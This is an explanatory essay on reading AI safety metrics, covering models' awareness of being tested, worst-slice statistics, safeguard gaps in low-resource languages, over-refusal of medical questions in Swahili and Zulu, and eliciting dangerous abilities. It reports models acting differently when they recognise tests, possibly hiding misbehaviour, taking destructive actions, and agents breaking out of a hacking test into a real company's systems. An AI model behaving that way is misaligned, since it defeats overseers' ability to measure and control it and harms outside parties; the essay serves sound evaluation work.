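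Developers now discuss whether models recognise that they are being tested in system cards, the documents they publish about a model's tests. According to the post *where we are on evaluation awareness*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested in 10% to 15% of behavioural audits, compared with 1% to 3% for earlier models. Anthropic withheld the full results of three extreme scenarios from its card for Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model often recognised them as tests, according to a passage quoted by the software developer Simon Willison. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to assess one leading model's alignment for the same reason.

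An evaluator can split the results by whether the model mentioned a test, but the difference between the two groups is only a correlation. Suppose a model gets 100 blatantly harmful requests and 100 subtle ones. It mentions a test in 60 of the blatant cases and 10 of the subtle ones. It refuses 90% of the blatant requests and 40% of the subtle ones, whether or not it mentions a test. Overall, it refuses 83% of requests when it mentions a test and 55% when it doesn't, even though noticing the test has no effect on its answers.

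The split also misses models that notice a test without mentioning it. Heidari and colleagues studied six open models and could partly distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones using the models' internal activity. But at least 93.9% of each model's responses contained no sign of test awareness, and the internal signal barely predicted which responses would contain one. *Section 4a*, a summary of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that in about 29% of audit transcripts the model privately considered whether it was being tested.

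Even the "aware" runs include different kinds of awareness, and *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) recommends reporting each kind separately instead of giving one overall rate. In the paper's experiments, Qwen3-32B complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it interpreted the request as a test of its ability to follow instructions than when it interpreted the request as a test of its limits.

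An experiment could test whether awareness changes behaviour:

1. Add a randomly chosen text to each request: a hint that it is a test, a hint that it comes from a real user, or irrelevant text of the same length.
2. Have people check that the hints don't make the request itself look more or less harmful.
3. Check that the hints change how often the model shows awareness.
4. Compare refusals between the groups as assigned, not between runs that do and don't mention a test.

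The last step matters because sorting the runs by what the model wrote would bring back the original problem.

Researchers can also suppress the internal activity associated with a model's awareness of being tested. When Anthropic did this with Opus 4.6, the model became modestly more willing to cooperate with misuse, according to a system card passage quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*. Anthropic suggests two explanations. The model may be more willing to help with misuse when it thinks a request is real. Or checking whether a request is a test may be part of how it recognises misuse, in which case it would also run this check on real requests. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the Mythos Preview card, describes a similar increase in cooperation with misuse but little effect on deception or power-seeking.

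Suppressing evaluation awareness can also change a model's other behavior. In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) identified units in the open model QwQ-32B whose activity differed when the model wrote about being tested. They fixed these units at their usual level for other text, and did the same to randomly chosen units as a control. Fixing the first set almost stopped the model from mentioning tests, but also made it refuse fewer harmful requests.

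But refusals fell even on questions where the model hadn't mentioned a test. On these, the refusal rate dropped from 56.5% to 46.4%, compared with 54.5% when the researchers changed random units instead. They estimate that losing the written remarks about being tested explains only 4% to 10% of the overall fall in refusals, and that about half came from losing the units' direct contribution to refusing. Unspoken awareness of being tested could explain at most 39% to 47%. These estimates come from one model, but they show why we can't infer from a fall in refusals after suppression how the model would treat a request it believed was real.

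A more direct remedy is to make tests harder for models to recognise. Williams and colleagues found that their simulated conversations triggered evaluation awareness about as often as real ChatGPT traffic, and far less often than traditional tests.

### Requests an attacker can choose

The weak slice's share of ordinary traffic is irrelevant to the claim that no accessible kind of request defeats the safeguards, because an attacker can send only requests of that kind. If each request has an independent 20% chance of success, the attacker has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. Using the overall failure rate of 0.5% instead would give an estimate of about 5%.

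The evaluator therefore needs the worst-stratum score. A slice with no failures is reassuring only if it is large enough. If a model fails none of *n* prompts, the upper 95% limit on its true failure rate is:

**limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)**

If a model gives no unsafe responses to 30 prompts from a slice, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate for that slice is about 9.5%. A model with that failure rate would still give 30 safe responses in a row 5% of the time, and an attacker making ten independent attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one success. For larger slices, the limit is close to 3/*n*, where *n* is the number of prompts. An evaluator needs 299 prompts without a failure to bring the limit below 1%.

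The upper limit on the failure rate applies to one slice at a time. If 20 slices each have 30 prompts and no failures, the limit that holds for all of them together with 95% confidence is about 18%. Clean results on any number of slices don't show that the safeguards would also stop an untested kind of request. The evaluator can claim only that none of the tested kinds gets past the safeguards more often than a stated rate.

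### Safeguards by language

Language is an obvious way to split a safety test because an attacker can choose it. Several studies from 2026 found weaker safeguards in low-resource languages, which have relatively little training text. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) reports that models refused harmful requests less often in these languages but still answered harmless ones, so a general inability to follow instructions in the language doesn't explain the drop in refusals. The models' internal activity still distinguished harmful from harmless requests well above chance in all 23 languages tested, so the models seem to have failed to act on a difference they could detect.

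*Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) reports that unsafe-answer rates for open models, averaged across low-resource languages, range from about 1% to 37% depending on the model.

Closed models' safety scores also vary by language. *IndicSafe* (2026) found that the safe-response rates of models including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o mini were lower in some South Asian languages than in Hindi, Tamil and Urdu. The study counted refusals and ambiguous answers separately, so not every response outside the "safe" category was harmful. These results don't show how well safeguards work in models released since.

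Safeguards can also fail by blocking legitimate questions. In *HealMed* (2026), GPT-4o refused 0.44% of medical questions across nine languages, but 1.5% in Swahili and 2.0% in Zulu. With 400 answers per language, that is about 16 refusals, 14 of them in those two languages. The counts are small, but they show how a low average can reassure a developer even when nearly all the refusals affect two groups of users.

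A judge's error rate can differ between languages as well as between models, so it needs checking in each language. For *SomaliBench Eval* (2026), which compares refusals in English and Somali, a native-speaking author checked a sample of the judge's labels.

### Whether the system lacks a dangerous ability

A low score supports a claim that a system lacks an ability only if the evaluator tried hard to draw the ability out. This work, called elicitation, includes giving the system suitable tools, good instructions and many attempts, and testing a version that doesn't refuse. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR both the final model and a "railfree" version.

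The number of attempts can make a large difference to the risk, because an attacker who can recognise a success needs only one. If a system has a 5% chance of completing a dangerous task on each attempt, it has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 independent attempts.

Scoring rules that are cautious for a product can also be reckless for a claim that a dangerous ability is absent. Suppose a system attempts 100 tasks that measure a dangerous skill, and a developer wants to show that it can do fewer than 30% of them:

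| Outcome | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Solved by an allowed method | 10 |
| Passed by a disallowed method | 15 |
| Refused | 20 |
| Tried and failed | 55 |

If only clean successes count, the system scores 10%, well below the limit. But it might also have been able to solve the 15 tasks on which it used a disallowed method and the 20 it refused, which would put its ability at 45%. Better elicitation could raise that further. The cautious estimate is therefore 10% for a customer who wants to know whether the system can do the job, but at least 45% for someone deciding whether to release it.

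The same reasoning applies to other choices and faults in a test:

| Choice or fault | Effect on the ability score | For "it can do the job" | For "it lacks a dangerous ability" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting disallowed methods as failures | Lowers it | Cautious | Incautious |
| Counting refusals as failures | Lowers it | Cautious | Incautious |
| Too few attempts or poor tools | Lowers it | Cautious | Incautious |
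| Remembered answers | Raises it | Incautious | Cautious |
| Shortcuts that earn credit | Raises it | Incautious | Cautious |

An AI system can demonstrate the dangerous ability a test measures by using a method the test disallows. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test of hacking ability and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Counting those runs as failures would have lowered the agents' hacking scores, even though the runs showed that they could hack a real company.

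The highest possible figure may be too high to be meaningful, as METR's highest estimate for Sol was, so always using it isn't a solution. In the example, the developer could close the loopholes and rerun the 15 tasks, and give the 20 refused tasks to a version that doesn't refuse. If those runs add 10 successes, the score is 20%, with a 95% interval of about 12% to 28%. That result would support the claim for this test and this level of elicitation.

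### Noise, trends and severity

One objection to relying on the worst slice is that the worst of many slices looks bad partly by luck. If 50 slices of 200 prompts each all had a true failure rate of 0.5%, the worst would usually show three or four failures. The weak slice had 40 failures, far more than that.

The worst score also depends on how finely the evaluator splits the results. Dividing the weak slice into 20 groups of ten would probably produce a group with four or five failures, even if every group had the same underlying failure rate of 20%. If each prompt were its own stratum, any system that failed even once would have a worst-stratum score of zero.

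The evaluator can limit this by choosing slices that an attacker could target, such as a language or a topic, rather than a group of ten unrelated prompts. The evaluator can also retest the worst slices on new prompts.

Averages are also better than small slices for tracking change. On 10,000 prompts, a rise in the failure rate from 0.5% to 0.8% would be statistically significant, while the failure rate in the weak slice would have to change by about 8 percentage points to reach significance. A developer who runs the same test on every new version can therefore use the average as an early warning.

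Opposite changes can cancel out in an average. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model did better than Sonnet 4.6 on most alignment measures but was slightly more susceptible to harmful system prompts (system prompts are the instructions a product's operator gives a model).

A fall in detected harm is reassuring only if the chance of detecting harm has stayed the same. METR was somewhat reassured that Sol's misbehaviour was obvious enough for OpenAI to catch. It would become more concerned if future models showed much less misbehaviour, because they might have learned to hide it.

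The objection about severity is harder to answer. *Section 4a* reports that Mythos Preview took destructive actions unusually rarely, but that the consequences were more dramatic when it did. If the 40 failures in the weak slice are insults and one of the ten others is a usable recipe for a poison, the slice with the highest failure rate is not the one that matters most.

If evaluators score each failure by severity and add up the scores, the total depends on how many insults they think equal one poisoning. Reporting severe failures separately is more informative, but their rates are very hard to measure. Finding no severe failures in 10,000 prompts is still consistent with a rate of 0.03%, or 300 per million requests.

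### A checklist for reading a safety metric

1. **Claim.** Decide whether the number is meant to show that harm is rare, that no accessible kind of request defeats the safeguards, or that the system lacks an ability.
2. **Mix.** For a claim about ordinary use, compare the test's topics, languages, answer format and scaffold with those of the real product. If the shares differ, recalculate the average with the real ones.
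3. **Counts.** Ask for the number of prompts and failures in each slice. Where there were no failures in *n* prompts, read the result as "up to about 3/*n*".
4. **Worst slice.** For a claim about safeguards, look at the worst slice an attacker could choose. Check whether the evaluators defined it in advance and whether it failed again on new prompts.
5. **Elicitation.** For a claim that an ability is absent, check the tools, the number of attempts and whether the evaluators tested a version that doesn't refuse.
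6. **Direction of error.** Recalculate an ability score with disallowed methods and refusals counted as successes. If the claim that an ability is absent no longer holds, ask for reruns.
7. **Detection.** Find out who or what identified the failures, how often it was wrong, and whether people checked it in every language.
8. **Test awareness.** Ask how often the model showed signs of recognising the test, and whether the evaluators looked for signs outside its written reasoning.
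9. **Severity.** Look for a separate count of the most harmful failures.
10. **Change.** Before comparing two versions of a system, check that the prompts, conditions and judge were the same, then compare the slices as well as the totals.
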